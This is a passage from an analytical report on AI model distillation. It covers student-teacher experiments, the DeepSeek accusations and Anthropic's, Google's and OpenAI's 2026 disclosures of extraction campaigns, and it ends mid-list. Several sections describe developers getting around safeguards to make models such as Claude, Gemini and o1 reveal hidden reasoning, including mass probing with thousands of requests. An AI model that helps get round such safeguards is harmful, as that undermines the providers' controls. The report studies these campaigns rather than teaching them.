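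With 1.3 million general prompts, students of every size did better with traces on open-ended mathematics, the questions that offer no list of answers to choose from:

| Student size (parameters) | Score with short answers, % | Score with reasoning traces, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 |

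The teacher scored 92.1%. The largest student came much closer on multiple-choice mathematics, scoring 90.9% against the teacher's 94.6%. Multiple-choice tests can therefore make a student look nearly as good as its teacher when it still does much worse on problems that don't list possible answers.

Traces were 5 to 20 times longer than ordinary answers, so their advantage largely disappeared at equal compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, with a fifth of the training compute. Traces were competitive only on open-ended tasks and for students with at least 7 billion parameters. Even then, training on short answers first and then on traces, with traces making up between a quarter and a half of the examples, gave most of the benefit.

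These figures cover only fine-tuning, since the Qwen base models already existed. An excluded developer could also start from an existing base model, and can download a larger one for free. With few chips, it may gain more by fine-tuning the larger model on short answers, unless the goal is difficult open-ended work, where access to a frontier model would be most useful.

Boizard and colleagues also trained students only on 300,000 mathematics prompts, which shows how far reasoning carries over to other subjects. Compared with short answers to the same kind of prompts, reasoning traces raised the largest student's score on general multiple-choice questions from 81.5% to 90.3%, but slightly lowered its score on general open-ended tasks. They cut the smallest student's open-ended score from 31.8% to 8.2%. A student evidently needs some spare capacity before it can generalise from mathematics.

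### When a stronger teacher stops helping

Companies also distil during pre-training, by training the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple and Oxford worked out when this beats ordinary pre-training (*Distillation Scaling Laws*, 2025). Their experiments used students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens.

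A scaling law predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. For ordinary pre-training, they used this form:

L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L is the loss, the model's average cross-entropy in predicting the next token, so lower is better. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its training data, because text is never completely predictable. Researchers fit the other constants to experimental results. Increasing N or D shrinks the terms in brackets, but by less and less.

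A distilled student's predicted loss depends on the student's size, the number of distillation tokens and the teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only because they affect the teacher's loss. A small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one trained briefly, if both predict text equally well.

Distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has other uses that justify training it, and if the student's training budget stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data and compute, ordinary training always does at least as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to produce one student, training the student directly is more efficient.

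An excluded developer with somebody else's weights automatically meets the first condition. Under the second, distillation helps most when resources are tight, and its advantage fades as they grow. Distillation of this kind would help a developer with limited compute get a decent base model sooner, but it would not let a well-funded one improve indefinitely just by copying.

Busbridge and colleagues also measured the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, the student improves at first, then stops improving, and eventually gets worse. A better teacher makes finer distinctions, and its predictions move further from anything the student can reproduce. The researchers attribute the gap to a difference in learning capacity, which includes both the model's size and how easily training can find a good solution.

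This does not mean that frontier models are too good to learn from. The study measured how well students predicted web text, and the students had full access to the teachers' probabilities, which API customers don't get. Among the 32-billion-parameter students trained on reasoning traces, the stronger teacher, R1, produced the better student. A capacity gap would also matter less to a company whose student is nearly as large as the teacher than to a private group that can only train a small model.

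### Coding agents

According to Anthropic, the campaigns against its models have mainly targeted tool use and long tasks, along with coding and reasoning. A coding agent reads a project, edits files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. The record of these actions and their results, called a trajectory, serves as training data in place of a reasoning trace.

Skill at solving self-contained problems carries over only partly to agentic work. DeepSeek built R1, a reasoning model, and V3, an ordinary assistant, on the same base model. On LiveCodeBench, which uses programming contest problems, R1 scored 65.9% and V3 scored 36.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software, the scores were much closer, at 49.2% and 42.0%. A developer who wants a good agent will probably need trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work,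 as well as worked solutions to contest problems.

*Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) describes a public collection of more than 200,000 trajectories in nine programming languages, generated by two open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B. Students trained on it resolved 61.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% in SWE-bench Pro, a harder version. These scores partly reflect what the students could do before training, so they don't measure how much the trajectories added.

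*SWE-OPD* (2026) gives scores from before and after. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, was already a capable coding model and resolved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified. The experimenters used on-policy distillation, which outsiders can't easily apply to a closed model, with about 5,000 training tasks and a larger teacher, Qwen3.6-27B. They tried two versions of the training objective:

| Benchmark | Student before, % | Gain, first version | Gain, second version |
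|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 57.9 | 2.6 points | 3.8 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | 35.9 | 3.5 points | 2.0 points |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 43.0 | 2.8 points | 2.2 points |

These gains are real but small compared with those in mathematics. The student had less room to improve, and the teacher was only three times its size. Distilling from a frontier model might produce larger gains.

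How developers prepare the trajectories also matters. They usually have the teacher attempt each task many times and keep the attempts that pass the tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) compares ways of building the training data for students with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Its method, which spends extra compute on curating the trajectories, did better than collecting successful attempts. Spending that compute on four times as many teacher attempts instead did not close the gap. The number of exchanges a company collects is therefore a poor guide to how much its model gains.

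Reinforcement learning also improves performance. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports that its 4-billion-parameter agent beat two versions of an earlier agent of the same size. It led the version trained only on examples by 11.3 points and the version that also had reinforcement learning by 5.5, so reinforcement learning added 5.8 points to the earlier agent's score. *SWE-TRACE*'s own results reflect a combination of synthetic trajectories, reinforcement learning and extra guidance while the agent works, so they don't isolate the contribution of distillation.

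Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the company's own research found "significant uplift" from distillation in agentic work, coding, data analysis and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected. It adds that capability gains can spread to subjects the exchanges barely touch.

Anthropic did not publish the student's size or prior abilities, the benchmarks, the number of exchanges or the size of the gain. "Fewer" is hard to interpret because the campaigns Anthropic describes range from about 400,000 exchanges to more than 151 million. DeepSeek's results with 800,000 samples make the claim plausible, and the students trained only on mathematics give some support to the idea that reasoning carries over to other subjects. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter. It also has its model's full reasoning,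 which outsiders have to extract by trickery or do without. If its researchers trained the student on that reasoning, the student may have gained more than an outsider's would.

### Larger students

Most of the students in these public experiments had 32 billion parameters or fewer, compared with 671 billion for R1. *SWE-Trail* (2026) fine-tuned a larger student, with 124 billion parameters, on 1,500 coding trajectories, five for each of 300 software faults. But it compares ways of collecting trajectories and doesn't test whether a student does better with or without a leading teacher.

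Results from small students could understate or overstate how much distillation would help a large one. In the experiments by Boizard and colleagues, larger students made better use of traces on many tasks, so a student with hundreds of billions of parameters might learn much more of what a frontier model can do. But the modest results in *SWE-OPD* suggest that a large model has less to gain from imitation if its developer has already trained it with reinforcement learning. Methods that work on one model may also fail on another. In *SWE-OPD*, one of the two training objectives that helped the Qwen student made training collapse on a model from Z.ai's GLM family.

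A more informative experiment would train a model of that size twice, with the same base and reinforcement learning, and add a leading competitor's outputs to only one of the runs. It would also have to test both models on long, open-ended work, since scores on short problems can make a student look closer to its teacher than it is. Most of the companies with enough chips to run this experiment are parties to the dispute over distillation.

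## The accusation that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou funded by the trading firm High-Flyer, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier. R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam, and o1 solved 79.2%. DeepSeek gave R1's weights away, and newspapers reported that the model had cost about $6 million to build. American technology shares fell sharply, and within days OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had copied its models.

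If R1's abilities came mostly from OpenAI's outputs, then an excluded developer nearly reached the frontier by distillation, and a consolidation regime might prevent a repeat by guarding access to its models. Guarding access would not have stopped R1 if its abilities came from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning.

### The first accusations

In January 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest backer, began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. Bloomberg reported that in the autumn of 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation but would not give details. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's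 models, but did not describe it in the Fox News interview quoted by the Taipei Times.

The timing of Microsoft's observation is consistent with the accusation, since DeepSeek released V3, the model underlying R1, on 26 December 2024. But neither company published the volume of data, the requests or the reasons for linking the accounts to DeepSeek.

Users had also noticed in December that V3 often identified itself as ChatGPT. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute later told Congress that this happened because the distillation was so extensive (Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*). This is weak evidence of extensive distillation, because by 2024 the web was full of ChatGPT's answers, many of which mention its name, and a model trained on the web could pick up the habit without anyone at DeepSeek querying OpenAI's models.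 Mahmood also estimated in the same testimony that DeepSeek had probably used a few accounts to create a few thousand samples, which is too few to call extensive.

### The House committee's report

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP judged it "highly likely" in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation. The committee's two parties announced the report on the same day in different terms. The Democrats' release, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), described the model as "likely trained" on unlawfully obtained material. The Republican majority's release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), made the claim without "likely".

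Much of the evidence came from OpenAI. CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities* quotes a letter in which an unnamed OpenAI executive said an internal review had found that DeepSeek employees got around the models' safeguards to extract "reasoning outputs". OpenAI also told the House committee that DeepSeek had used its models to grade responses and to filter and transform training data, according to a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal (2025). It added that some of R1's reasoning and phrasing resembled that of its own models (CTech), and that DeepSeek had probably used open-source models too (Gizmodo).

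Others in the industry told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts with leading American developers. The law firm Mintz (2025) notes that leading companies expressed "high confidence" that DeepSeek had distilled their models.

These claims are more specific than January's. DeepSeek would have had to use aliases even for a harmless test, because OpenAI does not offer its services in China. Some grading also has an innocent explanation. DeepSeek reports R1's scores on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, two benchmarks in which GPT-4 Turbo compares pairs of answers, so running them means sending R1's answers to an OpenAI model. But these benchmarks do not involve filtering or rewriting training data, so that part of OpenAI's testimony, if accurate, describes distillation.

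### DeepSeek's account of the training

DeepSeek's main defence is R1-Zero, a model it built before R1 and also released. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero started from V3-Base, the version of V3 that had only been pre-trained, and learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate.

At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. A program checked the final answer to a mathematics problem, or ran code against tests, and gave a reward for success. A smaller rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the others to the same question:

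advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to write answers like the four correct ones. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, on about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as it began to check and revise its work.

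R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make a better product, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, known as cold-start data.
2. It applied reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers.
3. It used the resulting model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning samples, added about 200,000 samples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on all of them.
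4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, which also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek's first description of the cold-start data was vague. The January 2025 version of the paper, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, listed several methods, including "directly prompting models" for detailed answers, but did not name the models. According to the later version, R1-Zero generated the traces, a program kept those with correct answers, and DeepSeek-V3 and human annotators made them readable.

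That later version accompanied the paper's publication in the journal Nature in September 2025, after peer review. According to Nature's news report, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be completely sure of this. But other laboratories had since got good results from similar methods, and he thought DeepSeek had probably not needed OpenAI's examples.

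DeepSeek did acknowledge that V3-Base may have acquired knowledge indirectly from OpenAI's models. It wrote that V3-Base had trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied deliberately including OpenAI's text in the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training, when developers usually concentrate on their best data.

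This denial covers only pre-training, not the fine-tuning that turned V3-Base into the V3 assistant, and DeepSeek reused some of V3's fine-tuning examples in R1. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades developers on disclosure, gave DeepSeek no credit for explaining how it acquired its data, partly because the company had not fully accounted for the data used between V3 and R1. DeepSeek has also said that its pre-training data in general comes "mainly" from public sources and authorised third parties (South China Morning Post), which is hard to reconcile with the claim that V3-Base used only web pages and e-books.

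### Where OpenAI's outputs could have entered

Each stage offered a different opportunity to use another company's model.

| Stage | DeepSeek's account of the data | Possible use of outside outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of V3-Base | Web pages and e-books up to July 2024 | Acknowledged, through text already on the web |
| Fine-tuning of V3 | Mostly written by DeepSeek's own models | Direct: example answers, filtering and rewriting |
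| Reinforcement learning of R1-Zero | Questions with checkable answers | Slight: writing questions or reference answers |
| Cold-start data for R1 | A few thousand traces from R1-Zero, edited by V3 and people | Direct: reasoning traces |
| 600,000 reasoning samples | Written by R1 partway through training; V3 judged some | Judging answers, or replacing the samples |
| 200,000 other samples | Partly V3's fine-tuning data | Direct: example answers |
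| Rewards for helpfulness | 66,000 pairs of answers compared by V3 | Grading |

If DeepSeek had obtained traces from o1, they would have been most valuable in the cold-start data, where a few thousand could have made a real difference. V3-Base scored 59.0% on AIME after fine-tuning on the few thousand traces in that data, so fine-tuning gave it most of the mathematical ability that R1 eventually had. This agrees with the experiments in which a thousand traces were enough to bring out reasoning in a good base model.

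But DeepSeek had little reason to want outputs from OpenAI's models for mathematics once it had R1-Zero, which scored 77.9% and could generate as many traces as the company liked. This argument assumes that DeepSeek trained R1-Zero as it described. Outsiders can download the model but can't verify how it was trained, but DeepSeek's experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B showed that the method works.

R1 improved on R1-Zero much more in other areas. Scores on LiveCodeBench, the programming test, rose from 50.0% for R1-Zero to 65.9% for R1. Scores on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers on general requests, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%. Automatic tests can't score most general requests, so a strong outside model would have helped most with these. OpenAI's claims about grading and filtering are therefore more plausible for R1's training on general requests than for its training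 on mathematics.

### Whether DeepSeek could have copied o1's reasoning

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the start and showed customers only a summary, so DeepSeek could not have collected the full traces by buying access. DeepSeek also reports that it took o1's benchmark scores from OpenAI's publications because the main version of o1 was hard to reach from mainland China. It could have got around that difficulty by using accounts bought abroad under other names.

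The phrase "reasoning outputs" in OpenAI's letter could mean several things. DeepSeek employees might have got o1 to write out its hidden reasoning in the visible answer. They might have collected the summaries of that reasoning, which leave out most of the false starts and corrections. Or they might have asked GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant, for step-by-step solutions, which it gives to any user. OpenAI's mention of circumvented safeguards suggests the first, but its public statements include no example of an extracted trace.

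DeepSeek had little time to copy o1 extensively. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online about ten weeks later, on 20 November. Extracting a few thousand traces in that time is feasible, but o1's reasoning can't have reached V3-Base through the web, because the model's pre-training data stopped in July 2024. Competitors did learn from o1's release and OpenAI's announcement that training a model to reason at length with reinforcement learning worked. That knowledge may have helped DeepSeek more than any set of traces, but using it is not distillation.

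### What the $5.6 million covered

The famous cost figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, before R1 existed. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections. DeepSeek published the equivalent figures for R1 in the later version of the R1 paper.

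| Training stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

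R1's $294,000 excludes V3-Base, so the final runs for both models together cost about $5.9 million. Nearly all of that was for the foundational training. CyberScoop mistakenly describes the $6 million as the cost of R1's final training run alone, without the larger foundational training.

The computing figure is believable. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over 2.66 million chip-hours, that is around 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of an H800's peak speed at 16-bit precision. Good engineers can achieve this, so the figure doesn't imply that DeepSeek secretly used extra chips or a teacher model.

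DeepSeek's reported cost figures leave out most of what it spent. The V3 report explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments, and the R1 figure excludes trials on a smaller model. Neither figure includes salaries, failed runs or data. The House committee found that High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek and given it access to a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips.

American security agencies have since called the figure misleading for a different reason, that it omits the true cost of data obtained by distillation. In cash terms, that omission would be small. R1's 800,000 fine-tuning samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. Buying them all from o1 at OpenAI's early 2025 price of $60 per million output tokens would have cost DeepSeek about $260,000, less than 5% of the V3 figure. At GPT-4o's price of $10, they would have cost $43,000. The agencies have a better point if "true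 cost" means what OpenAI spent to make a model that could write the answers, because a customer pays almost none of that.

### OpenAI's memo of February 2026

OpenAI raised the subject again in a memo to the same House committee on 12 February 2026. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote its two main claims. OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees using disguised third-party routers, which pass requests on and hide who sent them. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models automatically for distillation. According to the Taipei Times, OpenAI also described networks of unauthorised resellers and accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American developers' work.

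The memo describes more clearly how DeepSeek allegedly got access, but it mostly concerns later activity and the training of R1's successor. OpenAI can see what its customers request, and sometimes who they are, but not what DeepSeek does with the replies. The published accounts of the memo don't include the number of exchanges or any match between particular outputs and DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. When the White House made a wider accusation against Chinese companies that April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander" (PC Gamer).

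FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, mentions that in 2025 some developers also suspected that the updated R1, released at the end of May, had been trained on output from Google's Gemini. Similar writing can suggest this but can't prove it, because both models may have trained on similar text.

### The agencies' advisory and its dates

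On 8 September 2026, three American agencies made the accusation themselves. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of the companies' model development.

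They described an organised campaign by DeepSeek to produce synthetic training data. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between "late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of those models did not exist when DeepSeek first released R1 and V3. The table pairs ten of them with the next release in the R1 or V3 series.

| American model | Released | Next R1 or V3 release | Time between |
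|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, 26 December 2024 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 | 7 months |
| Claude 3.7 | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 6 weeks or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 | 6 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 6 weeks |
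| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 16 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 | 2 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 | 9 weeks |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not names of OpenAI products. They may be GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, although the first could also be GPT-4o mini, released in July 2024.

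Of the models on the list, the original V3 and R1 could therefore have learned only from GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps one of the small models. The Gemini previews, Claude 3.7 and Grok 4 could have contributed to later updates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out on the same day as an experimental version of V3.2, so unless DeepSeek had early access, it could have used Sonnet 4.5 only for the finished V3.2 in December 2025. That is well outside a period ending in mid-2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are hard to fit into that period too.

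The agencies may have used "R1 and V3" to mean every version with those names, in which case the list of models could be right but the stated period must be wrong. They seem to have done the same with MiniMax's M2, which came out in October 2025, because they wrote that MiniMax improved it using Gemini 3 Pro, which was released that November. Alternatively, they may have listed every model DeepSeek was seen using and assumed that it had distilled all of them. In the advisory, they also listed GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model's weights under a licence that lets anyone use it, so they did not separate forbidden sources from permitted ones.

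The list does not include o1. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are on it and certainly existed before R1, are ordinary assistants without hidden reasoning. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled skills including legal work, creative writing, question answering and acting as an agent. They mention reasoning capabilities in general terms, but not mathematics or contest programming, the skills R1 became known for. These details better fit the theory that DeepSeek used American models to improve R1's general answers than the theory that it copied o1's reasoning.

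The claim that distillation is the core of DeepSeek's development is hard to reconcile with V3's pre-training, which used 14.8 trillion tokens, thousands of times more than the "billions" the agencies attribute to all six companies. A few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour, so even a small amount of distilled data can matter, but nobody can distil a base model like V3-Base from a few billion tokens of chat.

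### What is admitted, alleged and asserted

DeepSeek admits that V3-Base trained on web pages containing OpenAI's answers, and it openly used GPT-4 Turbo as a judge in benchmarks. It has not admitted deliberately training R1 on any American model's outputs. Mahmood cites DeepSeek's paper as the source for the few thousand samples in the original attack, but according to that paper, its few thousand cold-start traces came from R1-Zero.

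OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek employees hid their identities, extracted reasoning, collected outputs automatically and used OpenAI's models to grade and filter data. Its evidence is its own account records, which it has described but not published, and as a competitor it has an interest in the outcome. Microsoft's reported observations and the committee's interviews support the claim that DeepSeek had access to OpenAI's models. Some of OpenAI's outputs probably went into the post-training of V3 or R1, given the number of separate claims and how common the practice was. They probably contributed little to R1's reasoning, because R1-Zero did nearly as well in mathematics without them.

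Sacks said there was substantial evidence but did not present it. In their account of DeepSeek, the three agencies also did not explain how they had traced outputs from American models into R1 or V3, or how they knew that distillation was central to DeepSeek's work. They may have intelligence they can't release. Without it, their list of models better supports a claim about DeepSeek's 2025 updates than one about the version of R1 that alarmed investors in January 2025.

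## What companies and governments reported in 2026

Distillation is a serious threat to a consolidation regime only if excluded developers can get a leading model's outputs in large quantities. In 2025 there was little public evidence about whether they could, and most of it concerned DeepSeek. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all reported attempts to distil their models, and Anthropic published counts for most of the companies it accused.

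### Anthropic's three disclosures

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, but it has accused seven Chinese developers of distilling the model. It made the first accusations in a public post in February, the next in a letter to two senators dated 10 June, and the rest in a report on misuse in September. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, describes the letter.

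| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges (more than) | What it sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
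| Alibaba | September | May to July | 151 million | Reasoning traces, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | 23 million | Reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | Reasoning traces |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | September | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | Reasoning traces, grading, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | Coding sessions, grading |

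These counts can't be added together because both of Alibaba's include May and the first days of June. The other periods vary in length, so daily averages are easier to compare. Alibaba's later count averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, DeepSeek's 860,000, Moonshot's 250,000, Z.ai's 200,000 and Xiaomi's 20,000. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily average over those two weeks was about half of Alibaba's.

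Older totals still circulate. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, gives a total of 44.8 million exchanges. That total uses only the February and June disclosures and is less than a third of Anthropic's September count for Alibaba alone.

In February, Anthropic mostly described companies collecting examples of coding and tool use. By September, four of the five companies with new counts sought Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of these, but it said the four companies got Claude to write out its reasoning or recovered the hidden version. One unnamed developer tested more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed, and used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If this is right, hiding the traces makes them harder to collect but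 doesn't stop a determined competitor from getting them.

Alibaba's staff also used Claude for research help that doesn't count as distillation, such as building infrastructure for developing models and studying model architectures.

Anthropic reported in February that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Z.ai tried to get hacking skills from Fable 5, the strongest Claude model then on general sale, but gave up because of the model's extra safeguards and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model. The disclosures therefore support the premise that excluded developers can get outputs from models on general sale, but contain no evidence that they can get them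 from models that a company keeps to itself or offers only to selected customers.

### Customers who were talking to Claude

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own models' work. Over ten days, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts that Anthropic considers fraudulent. It kept at least some of the exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. DeepSeek relayed requests from users who reached its models through certain coding tools. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model but later ran their saved sessions through Claude to make training data.

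A company that does this gets realistic tasks that it would otherwise have to write or buy, but its customers bear a risk they don't know about. One engineer working on a system for a large Chinese state-owned company entered internal code and working passwords from several firms into what appeared to be Moonshot's model, Kimi. All of the code and passwords went to Anthropic.

Relaying also makes models harder to compare. 林 (2026) points out in the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that people who praised one of these answers were partly judging Claude. Outsiders can avoid the problem by downloading and testing the published weights, but tests run through a company's own online service are less trustworthy.

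Relayed requests probably made up a small part of Moonshot's 23 million exchanges from May to July. In the ten days Anthropic described, they came to about 30,000 a day, roughly an eighth of Moonshot's daily average over the three months. If those days were typical, most of the exchanges had some other purpose.

### Google and OpenAI

Google's account is much smaller and doesn't single out China. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested an attempt to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning traces. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and during 2025 it saw no direct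 attacks on frontier models by the state-backed hacking groups it tracks.

OpenAI has published less. After its February memo about DeepSeek, it accused Moonshot on 30 September of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Anthropic had already accused Moonshot twice, so two competitors now say that Moonshot distilled their models. That makes a mistake about Moonshot less likely, although both have similar reasons to complain.

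### The White House and Kimi K3

In a memo of 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, warned of industrial-scale distillation by Chinese entities. He argued that copiers could release products that seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. On 22 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released a week earlier (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

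Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, joked in reply that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Shen (2026) quotes him in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, alongside AI experts who called the accusation "political" and "reckless" and noted the lack of evidence.

Nobody could pre-train a model like K3 in two weeks, so Xian's reply is a good argument against the idea that K3 is simply a copy of Fable. It does not rule out distillation, which is usually done at the end of training, and fine-tuning on a few thousand traces takes hours. The window was also longer than Xian implied. Customers had some access to Fable before 12 June, when American export restrictions led Anthropic to switch it off worldwide, and they regained access around 1 July.

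Anthropic's findings only partly support Kratsios. In September, it reported that Moonshot extracted reasoning mainly from Opus, a less capable line of Claude models. It also wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and it mentions Fable only in the Z.ai case. Moonshot may well have used Claude's outputs in K3, but Anthropic's report doesn't support the claim that they came from Fable.

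### The resale market

Most Claude users in China are not trying to copy it. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes academics and engineers there who prefer it to Chinese models for writing code. They can't buy it directly, so they go to resellers.

Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, described this market in the newsletter ChinaTalk. A reseller, known in Chinese as a transfer station, runs a server abroad that passes customers' requests to the American provider and returns the replies. Customers pay in yuan through ordinary Chinese payment apps. They include professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies that build the model into their own products. Separate businesses supply the resellers with accounts, so when a provider bans one reseller, another can use the same suppliers and serve the same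 customers. China's rules on AI services technically forbid the trade, but most small resellers go unpunished.

Claude often costs 70% to 90% less through these resellers than from Anthropic. Qian gives three explanations, which Chinese developers call "one fish, three meals":

1. Resellers get access below the list price, for instance through discounts and shared subscriptions. Some also use accounts bought with stolen payment cards, though nobody knows how many.
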